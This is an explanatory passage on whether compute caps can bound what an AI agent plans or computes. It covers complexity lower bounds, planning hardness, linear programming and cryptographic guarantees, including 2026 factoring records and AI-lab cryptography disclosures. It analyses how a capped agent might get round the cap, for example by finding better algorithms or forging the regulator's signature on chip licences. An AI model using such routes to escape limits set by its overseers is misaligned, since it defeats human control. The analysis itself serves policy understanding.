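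Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a version for ordinary circuits, which its makers checked with the proof software Lean. For a list of $2^w$ numbers with 2w bits each, n bits in total, a circuit needs more than

$$\frac{n\,(w^{\eta} - 3)}{4}$$

gates once w is large enough. Here η (eta) is a constant above zero, but the proof shows only that it exists and does not give its value. If η were 0.1, for example, the formula would stay below zero until w passed 59,049, and a list of $2^{59049}$ numbers could not exist. So the result does not improve on 3,100 gates at n = 1,000, though it is a major advance in theory. The problem is also easy in practice, since an agent can sort the list and compare neighbouring numbers.

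### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

Theorists have proved much larger bounds for circuits that may use only some operations. In 1985 Alexander Razborov and Alexander Andreev independently showed that certain problems in NP have no polynomial-size circuits made only of AND and OR gates. One of these problems is finding a large *clique*, a group in which everyone knows everyone else. But these bounds may not apply to an agent that has the missing operations. For example, circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponential size for the earlier task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. With no limit on layers, and with gates that test whether exactly one of two bits is 1, 999 gates are enough for a string of 1,000 bits.

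The most important recent result of this kind is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in AI-written papers released on 23 November 2026. It concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, or matrix. To calculate the permanent, choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen numbers, and add up the products for every possible choice. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9:

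$$1(5 \cdot 9 + 6 \cdot 8) + 2(4 \cdot 9 + 6 \cdot 7) + 3(4 \cdot 8 + 5 \cdot 7) = 450.$$

The *determinant* uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which gives 0 for this matrix. The subtractions make products cancel in a way that allows a shortcut, so a program can find the determinant of an n × n matrix in about $n^3$ operations. No comparable shortcut is known for the permanent, and the best known methods take around $2^n$ operations. If every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent can be read as the number of ways to assign n workers to n jobs they are qualified for. In 1979 Leslie Valiant showed that even this case is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

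An *arithmetic circuit* starts with the entries of the matrix and some constants. Each gate adds or multiplies two earlier results, and later gates can reuse its output. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that such circuits can compute with a polynomial number of gates, and it includes the determinant. VNP contains sums of VP polynomials over all ways of setting some of their variables to 0 or 1. The permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that no arithmetic circuits with a polynomial number of gates compute it.

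As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's paper shows that an arithmetic circuit for the permanent needs at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

gates, where Ω means "at least some constant times". This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^n$. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs end with a diagonalisation.

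If the unstated constant were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would be about 3 million gates, only three times the number of entries in the matrix. The bound would reach $10^{20}$ gates only for matrices with about 10 million rows. So even for an agent limited to addition and multiplication, the theorem leaves a wide gap between what the agent provably can't do and what anyone knows how to do.

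A second OpenAI result from the same week has an explicit constant. The paper that contains the element distinctness bound also proves that an arithmetic circuit needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). For n = 1,000, that is about 2.8 million. The bound exceeds $10^{20}$ only when the matrices have at least about a billion rows, and reading matrices that large takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ steps. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for circuits that work on bits.

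An agent running on an ordinary computer can do more than add and multiply. For example, it can tell whether a whole number is odd by looking at its last binary digit. An arithmetic circuit that receives the number as a single value can't do this for all whole numbers, because it computes a polynomial, and a polynomial that equals zero at every even number equals zero everywhere. Access to the digits also lets the agent find out whether the permanent of a whole-number matrix is odd by calculating the determinant. The determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds, which doesn't change whether the total is odd or even.

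VP ≠ VNP therefore doesn't limit an agent that may use any bit operation. It also doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which consist largely of additions and multiplications but also round numbers and typically include operations such as replacing negative values with zero. Arithmetic circuits don't allow these operations. The best known methods can compute the permanent of a matrix with up to about 60 rows in $10^{20}$ steps. No theorem rules out a better method that would let an agent under that cap handle 100 rows.

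### P versus NP

P is the class of problems that some program can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input size. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Finding cliques is one of thousands of problems in NP with the property that if any one of them is in P, then all of NP is.

VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP, because a proof of P ≠ NP has to cover programs that manipulate bits in any way. VP ≠ VNP doesn't even imply the closest statement about bits, which according to *Computational Complexity* is that no polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with about $(\log n)^2$ layers can count the solutions to NP problems. That statement remains open, and it is weaker than saying that NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits at all.

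Most complexity theorists expect that P ≠ NP. Aaronson put his confidence at 97% before October 2026, lowered it to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. He thinks a proof that P ≠ NP could follow soon, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Fortnow points out that a proof would have to show, among much else, that a neural network fails to find large cliques whatever its weights are. Zamir suggested, according to Faisal, that the element distinctness result might raise a chance of 1% to 5%.

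Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish premise 2 for a particular cap. It would show that the steps needed to find cliques grow faster than any polynomial, but not how many steps an input of a given size takes. Suppose the best program takes $2^{n/1000}$ steps on inputs of size n. This growth is exponential and so consistent with P ≠ NP, yet an input of size 60,000 would take only about $10^{18}$ steps. The proof would also concern the worst case, and Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

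## Planning and search: hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

Planning means finding actions that lead from the present situation to a goal. Theorists have proved that many versions of this task are among the hardest problems in large classes such as NP. These results are about the worst case, and programs often solve large planning problems in seconds, so the proofs don't support some writers' conclusion that no AI could plan much better than people do.

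### How hard planning can be

The standard model is STRIPS planning, named after a 1971 program. It describes a situation as a list of conditions, each true or false, such as "the door is open". An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. The question is whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) worked out how hard this question is for different kinds of actions.

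Suppose that actions can make conditions true but never false. With n conditions, a plan then needs at most n actions, because we can drop any action that makes nothing new true. A plan that short is quick to check, so the problem is in NP. Finding the plan can still be hard, because one action may make a condition true that another action needs to be false. Bylander proved that this version is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in NP and a program can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it.

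If actions can also make conditions false, plans can be far longer. For example, a row of 100 switches might work like a binary counter. The agent can turn a switch on only when all the switches to its right are on, and doing so turns those off. Getting from all off to all on takes $2^{100} - 1$ actions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, so an agent with $10^{20}$ steps can't even write the plan down.

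Finding out whether such a plan exists takes little memory. To check whether N actions can lead from situation A to situation B, a program tries every situation M as the halfway point. For each M, it checks whether N/2 actions can lead from A to M, then reuses the same memory to check whether another N/2 can lead from M to B. It does each of these checks by halving again. After about 100 halvings only single actions remain, so the program never stores more than a few hundred situations at once, although it takes an enormous number of steps.

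PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the input size. Bylander proved that STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete, so a fast program for it would give a fast program for everything in PSPACE, including all of NP. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. If actions have only one of each, planning is at least as hard as any problem in NP, but Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that nobody knows whether it is harder.

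Games against an opponent can be harder still. *EXPTIME* is the class of problems that a program can solve in an exponential number of steps, and *EXPTIME-complete* problems are the hardest in that class. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given chess position on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. They let the number of pieces grow with the board and left out the rules that end long games in a draw. By the time hierarchy theorem, which doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, every program for this task must take exponentially many steps on some positions. Nobody has proved anything similar for NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems, since even P ≠ PSPACE is open. The chess theorem is about growth with n, so it doesn't give a number of steps for the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

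Chance and hidden information also affect the difficulty of planning. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) analyzes planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. If the agent always sees which situation it is in, a program can find the best policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of situations. If the agent sees only part of the situation, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The best action may then depend on everything the agent has observed so far, and with two possible observations at each of 100 moments there are $2^{100}$ possible histories. Even the fully observed problem is easy only when there are few enough situations to list, and a STRIPS problem with 100 conditions has about $10^{30}$ situations.

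Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng studied an agent that knows its world only through a simulator. The agent submits a situation and an action, and gets a sample of what happens next. Their planning method needs a number of simulator calls that doesn't depend on how many situations exist but grows exponentially with the *horizon*, the number of actions the agent looks ahead. They also proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable. Suppose there are two possible actions at each of 100 steps, and only one of the $2^{100}$ paths ends in a reward. Each call can reveal the end of at most one path, so the T/N bound for black-box search applies. With $10^{20}$ calls, the agent's chance of finding the reward is at most $8 \times 10^{-11}$. An agent that can read the simulator's code may do much better.

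### Naam's argument

The novelist Ramez Naam argued in two guest posts in 2014 that complexity makes a sudden runaway to superintelligence very unlikely. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, points out that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet molecules with more than a few electrons still can't be modelled exactly. Chemists use approximations, and even the fastest of these take about $N^2$ steps for a system of size $N$.

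Naam then supposes that designing a mind gets harder with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a further 19%. Each improvement is the square root of the one before, so the total gain approaches

$$2^{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \cdots} = 2,$$

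and the process stops at a doubling. The square is an assumption made for the sake of analogy, and nobody has a unit of intelligence in which to measure the real relationship. The 2014 version had the AI designing a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objected that the AI could do better by copying itself.

Gwern's essay fills in the steps that a general argument of this kind needs:

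1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than others do.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If these premises held, AI would have only small effects. Gwern accepts the logic but considers every premise questionable or false. Premises 4 and 5 concern consequences in the world rather than what an agent can work out. Premises 1 to 3, if true, would support the claim that no program under a cap can plan much better than people do.

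One of Gwern's replies is that an agent can overcome steep growth by getting thousands or millions of times more computing power, but an enforced cap blocks this. Gwern concedes that Naam's assumption of fixed resources might suit an AI confined to a single computer, and a capped agent is in a similar position. The remaining replies describe ways to get more from the same number of steps.

### Approximate answers

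The *travelling salesman problem* is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, and 85,900 cities allow more than $10^{386{,}000}$ routes. Yet Gwern reports that solvers have found exact solutions for problems with up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

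Solvers can tell how close a route is to the shortest one without knowing the shortest route. They calculate a lower limit on its length by solving an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of a journey between two cities. Every real route is also allowed in the easier version, so its best answer can't be longer than the shortest real route. The gap between this limit and the length of the best route found is the most that a better route could save. Closing the last fraction of a percent can take far more computation than getting that close, and an agent planning deliveries rarely needs to.

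Approximation doesn't always help an agent that needs a guarantee. *Max-Cut* is the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a September 2026 proof, written by an internal OpenAI model, that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard. Similar results hold for planning when the agent sees only part of its situation. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, efficient methods for several versions of this problem can't guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best. The proof is unconditional for some versions and assumes something like P ≠ NP for others.

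These theorems rule out a fast program that does well on every input, but they allow one that beats 87.8% on nearly all the networks it is given. On ordinary inputs, they therefore give a compute cap no more support than the results about exact answers do.

### Typical problems

A planner can search for a plan of a fixed length by translating the problem into conditions on true-or-false variables, one for each fact at each time step, and giving them to a general solver. If the solver finds no solution, the planner tries again with more time steps. Gwern quotes Jussi Rintanen's 2012 results on benchmarks from planning competitions. One satellite-scheduling problem had 989,250 possible actions, and Rintanen's planner found a plan with 20 time steps. The translated problem had nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The solver took 14.5 seconds, including its attempts at shorter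 plans, and never had to undo a choice.

No physical computer could try all $2^{20{,}000{,}000}$ settings of those variables. The solver succeeded because most choices in such a problem force many others, so it rarely has to guess. Rintanen described these sizes as extreme cases, and competition problems aren't a random sample of what an agent might face. But these results do refute the premise that NP-hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes.

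Mathematics provides a more recent test. Dean and Naibo (2024) argued from complexity theory, in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, that settling open questions would remain difficult for computers. They represented the task as deciding whether a given statement follows from a set of axioms, which no program can do for every statement. They examined three successes of automated methods and judged them all to be brute-force searches that could settle only logically simple statements. Their examples of substantial open questions included the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson recounts that by late November 2026 Anthropic had released proofs of a generalised version of that hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP.

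The theorem that Dean and Naibo relied on is still true, because it is about all statements at once. But it doesn't support their conclusion about the questions mathematicians actually ask. People choose those questions partly because they hope for a proof of readable length, and the theorem doesn't show that such proofs are hard to find.

### Special methods, faster steps and easier problems

A lower bound may also cover a more general task than the agent's. Any program that sorts a million different items by comparing pairs provably needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can read the list once, count how often each mark occurs, and write the marks back in order without comparing them with each other. Similarly, Bylander proved that STRIPS planning takes only polynomial time if every action has one postcondition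 and never requires a condition to be false. A slightly modified version of the classic task of rearranging stacks of blocks fits this description. The agent can unstack everything and then build each new stack from the table up. Finding the shortest plan for moving the blocks is still NP-hard.

Complexity classes leave out constant factors, and Gwern argues that careful programming and specialised hardware could let one agent handle problems several times larger than another can. Whether this is right depends on how fast the number of steps grows with input size. Under a cap of $10^{20}$ steps, a method that takes $n^2$ steps can handle inputs of size $10^{10}$, and a thousandfold saving raises this to about $3 \times 10^{11}$. For a method that takes $2^n$ steps, the same saving raises the largest size only from 66 to 76, so Naam's intuition is correct in this case. But a better algorithm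 can help much more than a faster machine. A method that takes $1.1^n$ steps is also exponential, but it can handle inputs of size 483 under the same cap.

Worst-case hardness doesn't determine whether machines can outperform people, so a compute cap that rules out perfect play in a game may still allow superhuman play. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson points out that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains as well. To outdo people, a machine would only need imperfect rules of thumb that are better than ours. In Go, for example, deciding who wins from an arbitrary position on an n × n board is at least PSPACE-hard, but programs play far better than any person without solving that problem.

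An agent can also change the problem to make it easier. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker. Its makers can paint lines on the floor or attach barcodes so that the robot always knows where it is, instead of solving navigation in general. The same task then takes far fewer computing steps. How often an agent could do this depends on what it is allowed to alter, and complexity theory has no results about that.

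### Problems that seem hard on typical inputs

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) concedes that much of complexity theory is about worst cases and that AI relies on rules of thumb, but he argues that these rules have limits too. He expects that even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate answers to some classes of problems.

A complexity researcher who comments online as lazygraduatestudent made a similar reply to Gwern and gave examples of hard problems. One is working out who wins from a random Go position under perfect play, and by how much. The researcher thinks there is almost certainly no good method for this, and would not be surprised if a quantum computer the size of the galaxy failed at it. Other examples are breaking well-designed encryption and predicting chaotic systems.

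In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a measurement error of one part in a million becomes as large as the thing being forecast after about 20 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 10 days. This limit comes from missing information, so it is the same for an agent with a compute cap as for one with unlimited computation.

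A cap would matter if the agent had perfect measurements but could predict the system only by simulating it moment by moment. Some specially arranged systems come close to this. Fortnow's list includes a result on universal computation in fluid flows driven by an outside force. If a flow can carry out any computation, predicting it is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do, and Blum's 1966 theorem rules out a general method that is always much faster than running the program. Nobody has proved that ordinary weather has this property.

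Gwern answers that an agent may be able to control what it can't predict. lazygraduatestudent objects that a Go position is perfectly stable and still seems intractable, and Gwern replies that random Go positions don't come up naturally. They partly agree, since lazygraduatestudent expects a superintelligence to beat people even at hard problems and Gwern's essay accepts that no agent can be omnipotent. They differ on how many useful tasks resemble a random Go position, and neither offers a way to count them. Anyone who wants a cap to prevent a particular kind of planning would need evidence about that kind of planning, such as how solvers' running times grow on realistic examples, and even that evidence would cover only known programs.

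### Linear programming

*Linear programming* finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Airlines, manufacturers and power grid operators use it for planning. It can also solve problems of planning under uncertainty in which the agent always sees its current situation.

A workshop has 100 hours of labour and 80 boards. A table takes two hours and one board and earns 3 units of profit. A chair takes one hour and one board and earns 2. On a graph with tables on one axis and chairs on the other, the possible plans fill a four-sided region. Its corners are no furniture (profit 0), 50 tables (150), 80 chairs (160), and 20 tables with 60 chairs (180). At least one corner always gives the highest profit.

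The *simplex method*, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges, increasing the profit as it goes. Here it might start at making nothing, move to 50 tables, and then move to the mixed plan. Both corners next to that plan earn less, so the method stops there. For this kind of region, a corner with no better neighbour is the best overall.

With more variables, the region can have very many corners. A cube in d dimensions has only 2d faces but $2^d$ corners. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube on which Dantzig's version of the simplex method visits every corner. With 100 variables, the cube has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ corners, so visiting them all would far exceed a cap of $10^{20}$ steps. Bárász and Vempala's *A New Approach to Strongly Polynomial Linear Programming* lists this cube among the known difficult inputs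 for variants of the method. On practical problems, though, the number of moves is typically a small multiple of the number of limits.

The gap between theory and practice was already apparent in 1965, when Jack Edmonds proposed a formal standard for a "good" algorithm, which later became polynomial time. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) recalls that Edmonds gave the simplex method as an example of a valuable idea that a rigid standard might exclude. Recht adds that the standard can also be too generous, since a method that takes $n^{1000}$ steps is polynomial. Such a method would exceed a cap of $10^{20}$ steps on an input of size 2.

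On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof, written by AI, that no rule for choosing the next corner can remove the bad cases. Huiberts gives the background in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* In the early days of linear programming, Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough to get from any corner to any other, where n is the number of limits and d the number of variables. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's figure by only 5%, so a somewhat larger polynomial might still have sufficed. The new proof constructs regions where two corners are so far apart that no polynomial bounds the distance. On these regions, even a method that always took the shortest route along the edges would need more than polynomially many moves.

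This theorem covers every program that moves along the edges from one exact corner to the next, as a guarantee must, but it still doesn't constrain an agent. Huiberts reports that the smallest region in the construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, according to an AI system she consulted. Practical simplex programs also shift the limits slightly as they go, so they don't keep to exact corners, and Huiberts and her colleagues have proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

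Other methods don't use the edges at all. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the *ellipsoid method*, which encloses the answer in a shrinking oval region, solves every linear program in polynomial time. In 1972, someone who knew only the simplex method and the squashed cube might have wrongly concluded, from evidence that seemed strong, that some problems with 100 variables couldn't be solved in $10^{20}$ steps.

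Khachiyan's bound on the number of arithmetic operations depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have, so writing the prices to 20 digits instead of 10 can raise the bound even if nothing else changes. A *strongly polynomial* algorithm has a limit on operations that depends only on n and d. Theorists had looked for one for decades, and OpenAI released one on the same day as the proof about edges. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes both results. The practical gain is probably small, because existing solvers already handle most real problems well. If a compute cap counts arithmetic operations, longer numbers alone can't put a problem beyond the reach of an agent that uses this algorithm, although each operation on longer numbers takes more work.

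Kalai also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal play in two-player games with chance moves and no hidden information. Fortnow's list from 7 October had only *quasipolynomial* algorithms for such games, whose running time grows slightly faster than any polynomial. The new algorithm's running time is measured relative to the length of a full list of the game's positions. For n × n chess, that list grows exponentially with n, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem about n × n chess.

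## Guarantees that rest on cryptographic hardness

Most hardness results about planning concern worst cases, which an agent may never meet. A cipher that protected only a few unusual messages would be useless, so cryptographers design problems that should be hard on almost every instance. Users create the instances by choosing keys at random. Cryptographers also state how many steps an attacker may take. Cryptography is therefore the one field that regularly turns a step limit into a usable claim about what someone can't do, though the claim nearly always depends on an unproved assumption.

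### Security in steps and probabilities

Bellare (1999) distinguishes *protocols*, such as a complete scheme for sending private messages, from the *primitives* that designers build them from. One common primitive is the *block cipher*, which uses a secret key to turn a short block of data, often 128 bits, into another block of the same length.

Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, analysed encryption with a shared secret key in terms of *concrete security*. A scheme has concrete security with limits T and ε if, for every attacker that takes at most T steps,

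$$P(\text{the attacker succeeds}) \leq \varepsilon.$$

The probability is over the random choice of key, so the definition is about typical keys. Cryptographers usually count the length of the attacker's program as part of T, so the size of any tables prepared before an attack counts too. An older style of definition requires only that the chance of success shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as keys get longer. Like P ≠ NP, that requirement is about growth, so it can't be applied to a fixed cap.

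Designers can prove a good deal about a protocol if they assume that its primitive is secure. In *counter mode*, one of the methods that Bellare and colleagues analysed, the sender applies a block cipher to successive numbers and combines the outputs with the message. Suppose an attacker picks two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one, and has to work out which it was. Guessing is right half the time. After q blocks of 128 bits, the attacker's chance of being right is at most

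$$\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon + \frac{q^2}{2^{129}}.$$

The last term is there because a block cipher never gives the same output for two different inputs, whereas truly random outputs occasionally repeat. For $2^{40}$ blocks, or about 18 terabytes, the term is roughly $2 \times 10^{-15}$. ε measures how well any program with about T steps can tell the cipher from a random shuffle of all possible blocks. The formula is a theorem, but nobody has proved that ε is small for any practical cipher.

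A proof that secure ciphers exist would be very hard to find, because it would also prove P ≠ NP. Anyone who has a few messages and their encrypted versions can quickly check whether a candidate key is right, so finding the key is a problem in NP. If P = NP, a polynomial-time program could find keys, and no cipher of this type would stay secure as keys got longer. Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to show that secure ciphers exist, because P ≠ NP concerns only the worst case.

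### Guessing a 128-bit key

There are $2^{128}$ possible 128-bit keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. An attacker who tries $10^{18}$ keys per second for a year makes about $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ guesses. The chance that one of them is right is

$$\frac{3.2 \times 10^{25}}{3.4 \times 10^{38}} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or one in ten trillion. Even if an agent spent all of Aguirre's proposed cap of $10^{27}$ operations on guessing, at one operation per guess, its chance would be about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. A real guess takes many operations, so the true figure is lower.

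This is the T/N bound for black-box search, and it applies only to attackers who guess. A cipher can have many keys and still be easy to break. In one toy cipher, the key is a 38-digit number, and the sender adds its digits to the digits of the message, dropping any carries and repeating the key every 38 digits. There are $10^{38}$ keys, nearly as many as for a 128-bit cipher. But an attacker who knows the first 38 digits of a message, perhaps because every message has the same heading, can find the key with 38 subtractions.

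The claim that no method does much better than guessing is an assumption about a particular cipher. Skilled people have tried to break the cipher and failed, which is evidence for the assumption but does not establish premise 2.

The toy cipher becomes unbreakable if the key is as long as the message and the sender never reuses it. Every message of that length is then equally compatible with what the attacker sees, so unlimited computation doesn't help. This guarantee needs neither a hardness assumption nor a compute cap. It is rarely practical, because the sender and receiver must first share a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send combined.

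### The factoring records of 2026

RSA, a widely used system from 1977, depends on a different assumption, that it is hard to find the two primes whose product is a given large number. Each user publishes such a number and keeps its primes secret, because anyone who finds them can work out the user's private key. Scientific American recounts that the inventors' company published a list of these numbers as a challenge in 1991. RSA numbers now typically have at least 2,048 bits.

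Attackers can factor a large RSA key with far less work than trying every possible divisor by using the *number field sieve*, the best publicly known method for numbers the size of an 862-bit key. *New RSA number factored* puts the security of a key that size at the level of a 74-bit cipher key, which would take about $2 \times 10^{22}$ guesses to find. Trying every possible divisor could take around $10^{130}$ divisions.

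In 2020 a team used the number field sieve to factor RSA-250, an 829-bit number. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the work took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) on tens of thousands of machines. At 2.1 billion clock cycles per second, that is $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ cycles. An agent capped at $10^{20}$ cycles and using the same software would have run out a little over halfway through, but it could have finished if the software had needed half as many cycles.

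The record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that Lu used the same sieve and the same open-source program, CADO-NFS. Cognition's Devin coding agents helped move the most computationally demanding stages to graphics processors (GPUs) and tune the settings. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and Lu estimated that the longest stage had become about ten times cheaper.

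Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously for those ten days.

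These runs don't bring 2,048-bit keys within reach. The sieve's running time for a number N grows roughly as

$$e^{\,1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}}.$$

On this basis, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit number is about $3.5 \times 10^{10}$ times harder to factor than RSA-896. Weis's method would then need about $10^{12}$ GPU-years, or 100,000 years on ten million GPUs. The formula is only approximate at any given size and applies to only one algorithm.

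Scaling up from RSA-250 instead gives about $4 \times 10^{31}$ cycles for a 2,048-bit key. If we count a cycle as one operation, that is about 40,000 times Aguirre's cap. One tenfold saving in operations would reduce the margin to 4,000, and five would eliminate it. It is unclear how much the September results reduced the margin, because they were measured in GPU time and money, not operations. Making each operation cheaper helps an attacker with a fixed budget, but not an agent whose cap counts operations.

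Engineering progress of this kind gives some warning. Nadia Heninger, a member of the 2020 team, explains in SciTechDaily that cryptographers need regular records to update their recommended key sizes. A mathematical improvement might come without warning, and no theorem rules one out. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) uses the counting method from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to lower the proved upper bound on factoring time without random choices. The bound falls from about $N^{1/5}$ steps to one that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $N$. The sieve is already faster than that in practice, but no comparable theorem shows that factoring must take a long time.

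### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems currently in use.

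Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in "the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the weaknesses reduce security or destroy it. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, had been briefed. In a post that Tsai quotes, he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (another common basis for public-key systems) was affected.

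Whichever schemes they are, this failure differs in kind from the factoring records. In September, people ran a known algorithm more efficiently, whereas in December the mathematics turned out to be weaker than cryptographers had assumed. For some schemes, the true relation between T and ε had been worse than the accepted one ever since people started using them. An inspector could have counted a capped agent's steps perfectly and still been wrong about what the agent could do with them.

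A failed assumption can also stay secret. The two companies reported their findings to the government, but someone who wanted to read other people's messages would have kept quiet. Two groups found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could too, and the joint statement notes that "American labs are not the only research labs".

A later discovery can also expose data that was encrypted before it. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. If a message has to stay secret for ten years, the hardness assumption must hold for all ten. Switching to a better cipher in year five doesn't protect copies already taken.

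### One task at a time

Even if its hardness assumption holds, a cryptographic guarantee rules out only one task, such as computing a private key from the matching public key within T steps. It doesn't show whether the same agent can plan an attack on a network or write malicious software. It also doesn't rule out getting the key in other ways, such as reading a copy from an unprotected file, which takes few steps.

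People can still put that one task where it is useful, as with Aguirre's chip licences. If a chip accepted an extension only with the regulator's *digital signature*, a code that takes a private key to produce, an agent would have to forge the signature to get more computation that way. The cap would then help to prevent its own evasion by limiting the computation available for forgery. But enforcement would depend on the unproved assumption that forgery is computationally hard, as well as on engineering.

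### What still supports these guarantees

According to the joint statement, the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because they rely on different mathematics. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

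An unrelated discovery that week also raised concern about the new standards. Several of them rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, with extra structure that makes them efficient to use. For certain problems on structured lattices, Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm whose running time grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the result in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

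For a structure of size n, the number of steps the algorithm takes grows as $n^{O(\log n)}$. The standards use n = 256. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the algorithm would take $256^8$ steps, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$, which is less than a cap of $10^{20}$. But CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards this way. Older attacks need much less computation than that and are already far beyond practical reach, so the algorithm doesn't weaken the standards' concrete security. CIRG expects the algorithm to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

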